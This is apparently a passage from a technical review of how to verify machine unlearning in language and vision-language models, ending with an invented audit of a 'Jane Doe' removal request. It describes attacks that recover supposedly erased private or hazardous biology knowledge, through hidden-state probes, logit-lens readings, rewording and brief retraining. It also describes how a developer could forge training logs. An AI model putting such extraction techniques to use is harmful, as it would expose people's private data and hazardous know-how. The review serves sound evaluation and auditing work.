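Reisizadeh and colleagues trained generative probes on models unlearned with several methods, including SURE and two variants of NPO, SimNPO and SAM. They used TOFU's invented authors, news articles from the MUSE benchmark, and hazardous biology from WMDP. They plot the probe scores for each layer as curves, so the last column gives only the pattern.

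| Test | Model | Unlearning methods | At the output | From the hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 400 questions | Llama-3.2-1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | 15.6–18.6% right (26.7% before) | More right answers than at the output, for almost all methods |
| MUSE, continuing 100 articles | Llama-2-7B | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Overlap with the original text of 0–22.5 (56.3 before) | Much of the text, at several layers |
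| MUSE, 100 questions | Llama-2-7B | The same five | 38.7–53.4 (63.7 before) | Higher than at the output, in the final layers |
| WMDP, biology questions | Zephyr-7B | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Close to zero for all but RMU | Substantial hazardous content |

One MUSE question asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, which was 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the probe at layer 28 produced 2005 for all three.

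The generative probe recovered more hazardous content from RMU, the method that pulls hidden states towards a random vector, than from the other methods compared. RMU had looked robust when other researchers used linear probes on WMDP, and it had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods compared here (31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO). Scrambling the order of four options may be enough to defeat a multiple-choice test, even when a full answer can still be recovered.

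The results are good evidence that output scores miss something, but they don't show how much of what the scores miss is leftover knowledge. For Llama-2-7B, each "lightweight" probe has about 131 million adjustable numbers (32,000 tokens times 4,096). If Reisizadeh and colleagues split TOFU's questions at random, each probe was trained on about 16 questions about each author and tested on the remaining four, and some of the answers to those four may follow from the other 16. They report no reference model to show how well such a probe does without stored knowledge. The MUSE question test had only about 20 held-out questions, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points at a score of 50%.

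The unlearning was also weak in places. On the MUSE questions, the models' answers still scored at least 60% of what they had originally, so the models could still express much of the knowledge that the probes found. WMDP is the clearest case of knowledge that remains in the activations but no longer appears in the output.

### PARS: training against the probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues' remedy is Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It trains probes at four layers to recover the forget set, and trains the model to make even the best probes fail:

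$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

The forgetting term $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. $L_p$ is the set of probed layers, $\phi^*(\theta)$ are the best probes for the current model, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ is their total loss. Because of the minus sign, training the model pushes the probes' loss up.

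The table gives the MUSE results before and after a relearning test of 75 steps. Lower is better except in the last column.

| Method | Copied text | Copied text, after relearning | Questions | Questions, after relearning | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.3 | | 63.7 | | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 | 40.7 |
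| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

PARS did no better than SURE before relearning, but clearly less of the text came back with PARS afterwards. On TOFU its advantage was small. Before relearning, 13.0% of answers were still correct with PARS, compared with 15.6% with SimNPO, and after relearning PARS tied with NPO at 20.4%. With 64 sampled answers per question, the leakage score was 73.7 for PARS and 84.3 for the original model.

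The paper's headline claims are larger than these results. It reports "perfect" forgetting on TOFU, where the table shows 13.0%. It also reports that, relative to SAM, PARS cut copied text after relearning by 61% and question scores by 19%, but the scores in the table give reductions of 35% and 10%.

One of PARS's apparent successes may itself be evidence that something was removed. A membership test, which uses token probabilities to estimate whether a model was trained on a text, gave −1.8 for the original TOFU model, between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods, and −104.6 for PARS. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower as better, but a model that was never trained on the text would probably not assign it such a low probability. Someone could use such an extreme value to identify what the developer removed.

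PARS added about two hours of training and needed 15% to 50% more memory. It also trained against the same kind of probe that Reisizadeh and colleagues use to detect leakage, so an independent test should use a different kind.

### Looking for deleted answers in LLaVA's layers

*Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2025) searches a VLM's intermediate layers for deleted answers. Its benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 questions about pictures, and answering them requires general knowledge from the model's original training. The researchers edited LLaVA-1.5-7B to remove the answers, using a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the MLP of one language layer.

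They then used the logit lens in two main ways. They collected the most likely tokens at each layer, and they collected tokens whose probability rose or fell sharply from one layer to the next, because a model that retrieves an answer and then suppresses it should produce that pattern. An attack succeeded if the right answer was among 20 candidates. For comparison, they also asked the model reworded questions with altered pictures and collected 20 candidates from its ordinary answers. The figures are success rates in percent.

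| How the model was trained to forget | Most likely tokens at each layer | Sharp rises and falls | Reworded questions, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "I don't know" or a dummy answer | 77.7 | 93.0 | 78.9 |
| Towards a false answer | 42.3 | 47.7 | 48.5 |
| Away from the right answer | 30.0 | 29.6 | 45.5 |
| Towards uncertainty at several layers | 18.5 | 18.1 | 43.1 |
| Keep the answer out of the top tokens at several layers | 3.6 | 13.3 | 15.7 |

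Training the model to answer "I don't know" left most answers readable, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that such training hardly changed the probability of Trump's name. Head projection, the last method, did best. It trains directly against the attack in the first column, and the second attack succeeded against it more than three times as often as the first. When Patil and colleagues applied head projection to the projector instead of the language model, the first attack succeeded 20.5% of the time.

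For four of the five methods, reworded questions recovered more answers than either way of reading the layers. A test doesn't automatically become stricter by using a model's activations, and testers need both reworded questions and layer readings.

The main results don't include a comparison with a model that never learned the answers. Such a model's 20 candidates might often include the right sport or animal by chance, so some of the remaining 3.6% to 15.7% may be due to chance. The test also looks for single tokens, but many names and addresses are longer than one token.

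### Identity and perception in the last layer

The research behind AIM comes closest to examining a VLM's internal activations before and after it forgets people. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on the invented people in MLLMU-Bench. They recorded the last layer's hidden state just before each answer, for identity questions ("What is this person's job?") and perception questions ("Is the person wearing glasses?"). They then clustered the hidden states, without training a probe, and compared the clusters with a grouping of the same states by person.

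In the table, 1 means that the two groupings are identical and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict.

| Layer | LLaVA, identity | LLaVA, perception | Qwen, identity | Qwen, perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Last (32 or 36) | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In the last layer, identity questions about the same person were close together, regardless of the question's content. Perception questions clustered by type instead, so questions about shirt colour were close together regardless of who was in the picture.

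Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that a developer could remove identity and keep perception. AIM does so in two stages. First it learns one pattern of pixels that, added to the targets' photographs, makes the model say it can't identify them. Then it trains the vision encoder until the original photographs produce the same image features as the altered ones. With $g_f$ for the gradient of this matching loss, each update is

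$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big(\tilde{F}_{\text{full}} - \tilde{F}_f\big)^{-1} g_f.$$

$\tilde{F}_{\text{full}}$ is the saved record of how sensitive the image features are to each weight, and $\tilde{F}_f$ is the part of that sensitivity due to the targets. Weights that matter a lot for other people therefore change little.

After AIM, 82.7% of LLaVA's answers to perception questions about the targets' photographs kept their meaning, compared with 33.3% after MMUnlearner. AIM also largely removed the grouping of activations by person. But the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the targets fell only from 39.2% to 35.2%, so the groups can disappear while most of the measurable knowledge remains.

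Two of Lee and colleagues' checks help to explain this. No groups by person formed for photographs that the model hadn't seen in fine-tuning, or for new identity questions about the familiar photographs. The groups therefore reflect the particular pictures and questions in the training data, not a general ability to recognise the person. The last hidden state mainly determines the next token, so if the fine-tuned answers tend to begin with the person's name, all questions about that person would produce similar states. MLLMU-Bench's training data also has only one picture per person, so the analysis can't distinguish grouping by person from grouping by picture.

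### How much probing of unlearned VLMs there is

Very little work has tested what a VLM's internal activations still contain after unlearning. No study seems to have trained probes on an unlearned VLM that answers questions, though one may exist. Patil and colleagues instead used the model's own output layer, Lee and colleagues used clustering, and Balaji and colleagues compared how similar internal representations of harmful pictures were before and after training.

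The closest result from a trained probe concerns CLIP and a related model, MERU. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) removed the link between pictures of a concept and its name, but a linear probe trained on the image features could still separate the forgotten classes. This is expected, since the method was meant to remove that link and leave the visual features as they were.

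Further evidence from image classifiers shows why a high probe score is hard to interpret. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested four unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the forgotten class was about 0% at the output, but 70% to 83% when a new linear layer classified the features. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), the model stopped classifying aeroplanes correctly within the first few training steps, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

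A classifier retrained without aeroplanes may still produce features that separate them from birds and ships, because it has learned about wings, sky and metal from other pictures. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* notes that the retrained model already has such transferable features, whereas *Erased, but Not Gone* reports that the forgotten class is no longer separable after retraining. A tester therefore has to measure separability for the model in question.

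Some methods do lower the probe's score. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) reports that the score for CIFAR-10's aeroplanes fell from 95% to about 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. But if a retrained model would score 60%, a score of 10% means the method has also destroyed ordinary visual features.

### Why faces can mislead a probe

The same problem is worse with people. Suppose a tester takes 20 photographs of each of 50 people, including Jane Doe, and trains a linear probe to predict their names from the vision encoder's features. The probe then names Jane Doe correctly in 95% of new photographs of her. The encoder may seem to still contain her identity.

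But the tester supplied the names used to train the probe. A good vision encoder represents details such as the shape of the nose and the distance between the eyes, so it gives similar features to photographs of the same face and different features to other faces. The probe only has to attach a name to each group, and it could do this just as well for 50 strangers who were absent from the model's training data.

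Accuracy on the probe's own training photographs is even weaker evidence of what the activations contain. With features of 1,024 numbers, as in LLaVA's encoder, a linear probe can almost always fit any yes/no labels, even random ones, for up to 1,025 photographs.

A developer needs to remove the link from Jane Doe's face to her name, city and job, but shouldn't try to lower this score to chance. The specification requires the model to keep describing her hair and clothing and to keep recognising other people, and an encoder that can't tell her face from another would probably fail at both.

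### Controls for a probe

Four controls can separate knowledge in the model from knowledge that the probe has learned.

One control is to train and test the same probe on private photographs of consenting volunteers who weren't in the VLM's training data. If the probe identifies them as accurately as the targets, its score on the targets comes from face features.

There are two ways to shuffle the name labels, and they test different things. If every photograph gets a random name, the probe's accuracy on new photographs should fall to chance. A higher score points to a fault in the test, such as near-copies of a photograph in both the training and test data. If each person's name is instead replaced consistently, so that all of Jane Doe's photographs are labelled "Maria Silva", a probe that only groups faces will score as well as before, which shows that its score did not depend on the true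 names.

**Facts withheld from the probe.** A probe can be trained on other people's home cities and tested on Jane Doe, with no photograph of her or fact about her in its training data. It can learn how the model represents "Lyon" from other residents without learning that Jane Doe lives there. Testing for her name needs a different design, because a name belongs to only one person. As in *LUMOS*, the probe can learn from other people whether a typed name matches a photograph, and then score "Jane Doe" against the names of similar women.

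**Probing a reference model.** Training a new probe in the same way on a model that never learned about the targets shows how accurate a probe can be using only appearance, the wording of the question and lucky guesses. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) also compares the features directly, to check whether an unlearned vision model's features are closer to those of a model retrained without the targets or to those of the original.

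As in the relearning test, the tester should include a group of people whom the developer removed from the model with the same method. The invented results below are percentages of correct predictions. The city probe predicts one of ten cities.

| Model and data | Names of people in the probe's training data, new photographs | Home cities of people withheld from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96 | 62 |
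| Unlearned model | 95 | 41 |
| Unlearned model, people it never saw | 94 | 13 |
| Unlearned model, labels swapped between people | 95 | 10 |
| Reference model | 94 | 14 |

The name probe scores 95% but provides no evidence of remaining knowledge. The city probe does provide evidence, because it scores 27 points higher on the unlearned model than on the reference model.

### What a positive or negative result means

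With these controls, a positive result means that the unlearned model's activations contain information about the targets that a model without the knowledge lacks, which is enough to reject a claim of erasure. If the controls are missing, a positive result may mean only that the model can tell faces or questions apart.

Even a well-controlled positive result doesn't mean that the model uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether it affects the output. Causal tracing can test whether it affects the output. A positive result also doesn't mean that an ordinary user could recover the fact, since a probe needs the model's activations and usually labelled examples. The model can still meet a specification that only requires the fact to disappear from its answers.

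A negative result means this probe couldn't read the fact from these layers and positions with this amount of training data. It is useful only if the same probe finds the fact in the original model. If the city probe scored 15% there, a score of 14% after unlearning would not show that the knowledge had been removed. The tester should also try more than one kind of probe, since RMU passed tests with linear probes but failed tests with generative ones.

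The model stores knowledge in its weights, but its activations also depend on the question. After an edit to the vision encoder alone, a probe may find no trace of Lyon in the hidden states for Jane Doe's photograph, even though the language model still stores her connection to Lyon. The tester therefore has to probe the hidden states for text questions as well as image questions. If neither probe finds the knowledge, a relearning test can still reveal knowledge that no question activated.

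## What would count as verified removal

After running these tests, an auditor still has to decide whether the developer can truthfully say that its model has forgotten Jane Doe. Researchers have proposed several standards. The developer could show that its method produces the same kind of model as retraining without her data, that a statistical test can't distinguish the unlearned model from a reference model, that the model passes a fixed set of recovery tests, or that the developer actually followed the removal procedure it described.

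### Matching a model retrained without the data

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. The formal standard therefore compares two probability distributions over models. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) writes it for models trained on images and text. With $A$ for the training procedure and $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearning method, both of these must hold for every set $B$ of possible outcomes:

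$$P[A(D \setminus D_f) \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{U}(A(D), D, D_f) \in B] + \delta$$

$$P[\mathcal{U}(A(D), D, D_f) \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D \setminus D_f) \in B] + \delta$$

In Jane Doe's specification, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are pass marks, but here they limit how much more likely an outcome can be after unlearning than after retraining, or the other way round. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical.

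For example, let $B$ be all models that answer "Lyon" when asked where Jane Doe lives, and suppose that 2% of retrained models would do so by luck. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 2.2% of unlearned models may give that answer. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 5.4%. With $\varepsilon = 5$, it is above 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits how many unlearned models answer "Lyon".

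This standard is strong because $B$ can be any outcome, including one that depends on the weights. A small $\varepsilon$ therefore also limits what anyone could learn from hints, retraining, probes or tests not yet invented.

To prove such a guarantee, a developer usually has to add enough random noise during unlearning to hide the remaining influence of the forgotten data. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) does this while also limiting the size of either the gradients or the weights. Many other certified methods assume a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, but neural networks don't meet that assumption. No method seems to offer such a guarantee for a complete VLM.

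The standard is also very hard to check from outside, because $\varepsilon$ describes a procedure and can't be read from a single model file. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, estimate it by repeating the whole process:

1. Choose half of a pool of candidate data batches at random and add them to the training data.
2. Train a model, then unlearn those batches.
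3. Guess from the unlearned model which batches it had been trained on.
4. Repeat, and count the correct guesses.

If the guesses reliably beat chance, the unlearning left traces, and the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. The table shows these bounds for a small image classifier and a small text model.

| Unlearning method | Formal guarantee | Bound on $\varepsilon$, images | Bound on $\varepsilon$, Shakespeare text |
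|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (noisy steps with limited weights) | Yes | About 0 | Not tested |
| Update based on second derivatives of the loss | Only for convex losses | 142.5 | 4.2 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on retained data | None | 79.5 | 0.2 |
| Training on retained data only | None | 81.5 | 16.1 |

The proof for the method in the second row assumes a convex loss, but the image classifier's loss isn't convex. A bound of 142.5 means the guarantee has failed completely, since it would allow some outcomes to be $10^{62}$ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining.

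A low bound proves much less. Gradient ascent looked almost perfect on Shakespeare and very poor on images, so a developer who tested only the text would have missed the failure on images. The audit's settings also cap the bound. For model clipping, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used six large batches and 100 test runs. By their formula, even 100 correct guesses would have given a bound of only about 3.2, so this audit could not have detected a failure as large as those in the other rows.

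That audit also needed about 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning, including those used to calibrate the guesses. That many rounds are feasible for a classifier with 55% accuracy, but not for a VLM that takes weeks to train. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable". It proposes a different criterion and proves that a model that meets it and stays useful will approximately match the retrained one.

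### Passing a statistical test against a reference model

A less demanding standard requires only one reference model and one set of questions. The text-only benchmark TOFU uses a score called forget quality. The tester calculates the truth ratio (how probable false answers are compared with the true one) for every forgotten question, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. If $F_u(x)$ and $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are the shares of questions with a truth ratio of at most $x$, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between them:

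$$G = \max_x \big|F_u(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\big|$$

The test turns $G$ into a $p$-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the two models had the same distribution. A model passes if $p > 0.1$, as *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes the criterion.

A model can score badly on forget quality by forgetting too much as well as too little. In Lizzo and Heck's results for Llama 3, a text model, the untouched model had a $p$-value of about $10^{-15}$. Gradient ascent lowered it to $10^{-22}$, because the ruined model resembled the reference even less. NPO reached 0.03, and their own method, UNLEARN, reached 0.26 and passed.

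But a high $p$-value shows only that the test found no clear difference between two models, not that they are the same. With 400 questions (20 of TOFU's invented authors), a model fails only if the gap exceeds about 9 percentage points. With 40 questions (two authors), the gap has to exceed 27 points. A developer could therefore make passing easier by asking fewer questions. A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require enough questions to show that the real gap is smaller.

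The result also depends on the language and script of the test questions. After Lizzo and Heck unlearned facts in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Bilingual reviewers had approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations, so translation errors probably don't explain the failure. A model could likewise pass a test about Jane Doe in French and still give her home city in another language.

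Forget quality has worked poorly for VLMs so far. On CLEAR, Dontsov and colleagues replaced the $p$-value with a score based on the distance between the two distributions, where 1 is a perfect match. The LLaVA model scored 0.85 before any unlearning, and none of the 11 methods improved on that. DPO lowered the model's combined score on the forget set to 0.22, close to the reference's 0.19, but the model's forget quality was 0.84. The score was low for badly damaged models, such as one at 0.18, but it could not be used to tell useful unlearning from no unlearning.

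A model can also match the reference's scores and still differ from it internally. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, trained three LLaVA-type VLMs on 1,000 questions from general benchmarks, and a reference model for each on only 900 of them. They used six unlearning methods at three learning rates to make the VLMs forget the other 100. Of the 234 unlearned models, 170 still did well on the retained questions. Compared with the original models, 78% of these 170 were closer to the reference in accuracy on forgotten and retained questions, but 94% were farther from it in their activations.

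The 94% may look worse than it is. Khan and colleagues trained one reference in each setting, with the same random seed as the original model, so the reference and the original may have started out unusually similar. Without a second reference from another seed, we can't tell how much distance between activations is normal.

Their experiment with reordered answer options is stronger evidence that some knowledge remained. They first trained LLaVA on several orders of each question's options, so that it learned the answers themselves and not only their letters. After unlearning, they took the science questions that the models were meant to forget and got wrong in the original order. The models answered 25% of these correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the reference. On the other benchmark, the figures were only 9% and 7%.

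### Why a reference model is usually missing

Both of these standards need a reference model, which researchers can train for invented people but a developer usually can't provide for Jane Doe.

Khan and colleagues chose injected knowledge because it allowed them to train a matching reference model. Of the eight earlier VLM unlearning benchmarks that Chew and colleagues list, six also use injected knowledge. But injected knowledge seems easier to remove, so the strongest form of verification is available mainly where unlearning is easiest.

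A developer could prepare for this before training a new model by choosing a few hundred people at random, with their consent, and leaving them out of the training data. The finished model's answers about them would show how often it correctly guesses facts about someone it never learned about. This would give the auditor a fair comparison group, though not a reference for Jane Doe herself. It would work only if the developer could find and remove nearly everything about those people, which is hard with data from the web.

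### Passing a fixed set of recovery tests

Recovery tests don't strictly need a reference model, so an auditor can use them to test for knowledge of real people. They also support claims that outsiders can understand, such as "the model did not name her in any of 300 new photographs".

Lizzo and Heck suggest three levels of testing. The easiest uses the benchmark's original questions. The next changes the form of the question but not its meaning, for example through rewording, translation or a picture. The hardest includes deliberate attacks, such as special prompts and retraining. They add that passing all three doesn't prove a model has lost the information.

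The standard covers only the attacks in the set. If the set is public, a developer can also train its model to resist those attacks, as PARS does with probes. The auditor should therefore publish the types of test in advance but keep the photographs and questions secret.

A test may also fail to measure forgetting at all. Across all of Khan and colleagues' settings, poor performance by a membership attack, which tries to tell what a model was trained on, did not indicate that the model was close to the reference, which had never seen the forgotten questions. In one setting, the attack did slightly better on the reference (0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance) than on the original model (0.01), which had trained on those questions.

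Errors in the test itself can produce a pass too. Khan and colleagues found several that an auditor can check for:

- **Knowledge the model barely had.** After their training on MLLMU-Bench, the original model answered 18.9% of forget questions correctly and the reference 6.2%. With 100 questions, that leaves too little room to compare methods reliably.
- **Copies in the retain set.** The benchmark MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. A random split puts copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set, so the model trains on answers that it should forget.
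- **A scorer that accepts anything.** One rule counted an answer as correct if the right letter appeared anywhere in it. When the prompt left out the options, an untrained model scored 87% for the right letter and 84% for a wrong one.
- **Code that runs but does the wrong thing.** When the code computed the training loss over the whole prompt instead of the answer alone, the model no longer memorised the forget set. The run still finished without an error.

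### How many questions are enough

Suppose that a model leaks the target's name in a share $p$ of all photographs of a certain kind. The chance of seeing no leaks in $n$ independent photographs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no leaks in 300 photographs, $p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$.

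The photographs have to be independent for the claim the auditor wants to make. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, MMUnlearner's model named none of the targets in 300 new photographs, but these showed only three people, with 100 photographs of each. If the claim is about people in general, there are three independent cases, and the bound is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 63\%.$$

| Claim after no leaks | Independent cases | 95% upper bound |
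|---|---|---|
| The model rarely names these three people in photographs like these | 300 photographs | 1% of photographs |
| The method rarely fails, whoever the target is | 3 people | 63% of people |

A method that failed for half of all people would still have a 12.5% chance of working on all of three people chosen at random. Lin and colleagues instead selected celebrities whom the model had recognised in more than 400 photographs each, so even the 63% figure doesn't strictly apply to less famous people.

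Some claims fall between these two cases, because photographs of one person are similar without being identical tests. If $k$ is the number of photographs per person and $\rho$ the correlation between results for the same person, a common approximation for the number of independent cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With $k = 100$ photographs per person, a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ reduces 300 photographs to about 28 independent cases, and the bound rises to about 10%. The auditor cannot estimate $\rho$ from a test that finds no leaks, and so should report the number of people as well as the number of photographs.

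To show with 95% confidence that a method fails for fewer than 5% of people, an auditor needs to test 59 people and find no failures. Showing that it fails for fewer than 1% takes 299 people, again with no failures. Testing more photographs of the same people doesn't reduce the number of people needed. HFRU's model named a target in one of the 300 photographs, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.6% of photographs, compared with 1% if it had named none.

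The bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. It doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a photograph or wording that brings out the removed knowledge. The scorer can also miss leaks. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a bound for image generators that accounts for both sampling error and the error rates of the classifiers that judge the results. An auditor of a VLM could account for the scorer's errors in the same way by having people check a sample of the answers.

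### Proving which procedure the developer ran

An auditor could examine the developer's removal process rather than the model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an auditor can check an unlearning claim only if it is about that process.

Thudi and colleagues show that a developer can forge training logs for standard models and datasets. Each training step uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples, so the developer can replace a batch that contains Jane Doe's photograph with another that has almost the same average gradient. Replacing every such batch produces a log without her photograph that leads to practically the same weights. A dishonest developer could present this log as proof of retraining without changing the model at all.

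They show that weights can't prove which data a developer used. This limit matters less to someone mainly worried about what the model reveals. If the model answers "Lyon" when a stranger asks where Jane Doe lives, the developer has not fulfilled her request, whatever the log contains, and an auditor can discover this by asking the same question.

Cryptography can make it much harder to pass off a false log as real. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), the developer computes a proof that it trained the model on a particular dataset. After a deletion request, it computes a second proof that it ran the unlearning method correctly and that the new training set doesn't contain the deleted record. The paper tests this protocol with linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks, using three unlearning methods.

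A proof of this kind is strongest when the procedure guarantees removal, as retraining does. If the developer proves that it ran gradient ascent as described, Jane Doe learns only that it used a method that often leaves knowledge behind. The proof also covers only the listed record, so a different photograph of her could still be in the training set.

Developers can make removal easier to prove by designing the model for it. *SAFE* (2023) does this for image classifiers by training small adapters on separate blocks of data, much as Bourtoule and colleagues trained separate models. When a removal request arrives, the provider can drop a block and every adapter trained on it. But dropping an adapter doesn't remove anything the underlying model learned earlier.

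All these checks are harder if the developer is dishonest. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides verification into methods that examine a model's behaviour and methods that examine its parameters, which often need access only the developer can give. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) that a developer could get around both types of verification strategy they considered while keeping the information it claimed to have removed.

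### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent that the processing relied on, when the company no longer needs the data, or when the company processed it unlawfully. The exceptions include freedom of expression and information, which would probably protect facts about a politician's career more than an architect's home address.

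The article doesn't mention AI models or unlearning, so how it applies to a trained model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous, and that authorities have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

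The Board's test resembles a set of recovery tests more than a comparison with a retrained model, but the Opinion gives no percentage for "insignificant". The means that someone is likely to use also depend on access. They would probably include brief retraining if the developer publishes the weights, but would mainly be prompts and pictures if users can only ask the model questions. The test covers everyone whose data went into the model, so successfully removing Jane Doe doesn't make the whole model anonymous.

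An auditor's technical result can therefore be evidence for a legal decision but can't replace it. Khan and colleagues state that their audit doesn't test legal compliance.

### An audit of Jane Doe's request

In this invented example, the developer claims that its VLM no longer identifies Jane Doe from a picture, no longer gives her home city, and has lost the underlying knowledge.

The developer first gives the auditor a hash of the unlearned weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The auditor then chooses the test material, so the developer can't adjust the model to the test. The developer also provides the original and unlearned weights, the unlearning code, and all the photographs and questions it used. The auditor reruns the code on the original weights and gets the same file, which confirms that this code produced the unlearned weights.

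Jane Doe supplies 300 photographs of herself, taken on different days, that the developer has never seen. There is no reference model, so the auditor uses two comparison groups. The removed group has 60 people whom the original model recognized roughly as well as it recognized her. The developer uses the same method to remove each of them from a separate copy of the model. The unknown group has 60 volunteers who weren't in the training data.

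The auditor and the developer agree on the limits before any testing. When a limit applies to a difference, the whole margin of error has to fall within it.

| Test | Limit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 new photographs, each with four wordings; her name, job, employer or city in any answer counts as a leak | No leaks | No leaks | Pass |
| "Is this Jane Doe?" compared with the same question using wrong names | "Yes" at most 5 points more often for her name | 4% against 3%; upper bound of the difference 3.5 points | Pass |
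| 1,000 text questions about her city | "Lyon" at most 2 points more often than for names of unknown people | 1.1% against 0.9%; upper bound of the difference 0.9 points | Pass |
| Knowledge to keep, with 1,000 questions per group | At most 3 points lost in any group | Largest loss 1.2 points; upper bound 2.7 | Pass |
| Home cities after brief retraining on other facts | Removed group gains at most 5 points more than unknown group | 12% → 42% against 12% → 15%, so 27 points more | Fail |
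| Probe for home cities | Removed group at most 5 points above unknown group | 10 points above, with a standard error of 7 | Inconclusive |

The answers meet the limits, but the retraining result contradicts the claim that the model has lost the knowledge. It shows that this method often leaves such facts in the model, though not that retraining would bring back Jane Doe's own city. The probe result is inconclusive because, with 60 people in each group, real differences of zero and 20 points are both plausible.

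The developer has met her request if the specification only requires the knowledge to disappear from the model's answers, and the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, but not if it plans to publish the weights.

The auditor can't write that the developer has erased Jane Doe's data, that the method works for everyone or that the model complies with the GDPR. The auditor may sign this sentence:

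> "The model file with the attached hash did not give Jane Doe's name, job, employer or home city when questioned about any of 300 new photographs of her. With 95% confidence, the rate of such answers is below 1% for similar photographs and the same questions. In 1,000 text questions, the model was at most 2 percentage points more likely to answer 'Lyon' for her name than for unknown names. However, brief retraining restored home cities that the same method had removed for other people, so I do not certify that the knowledge is gone from the model."
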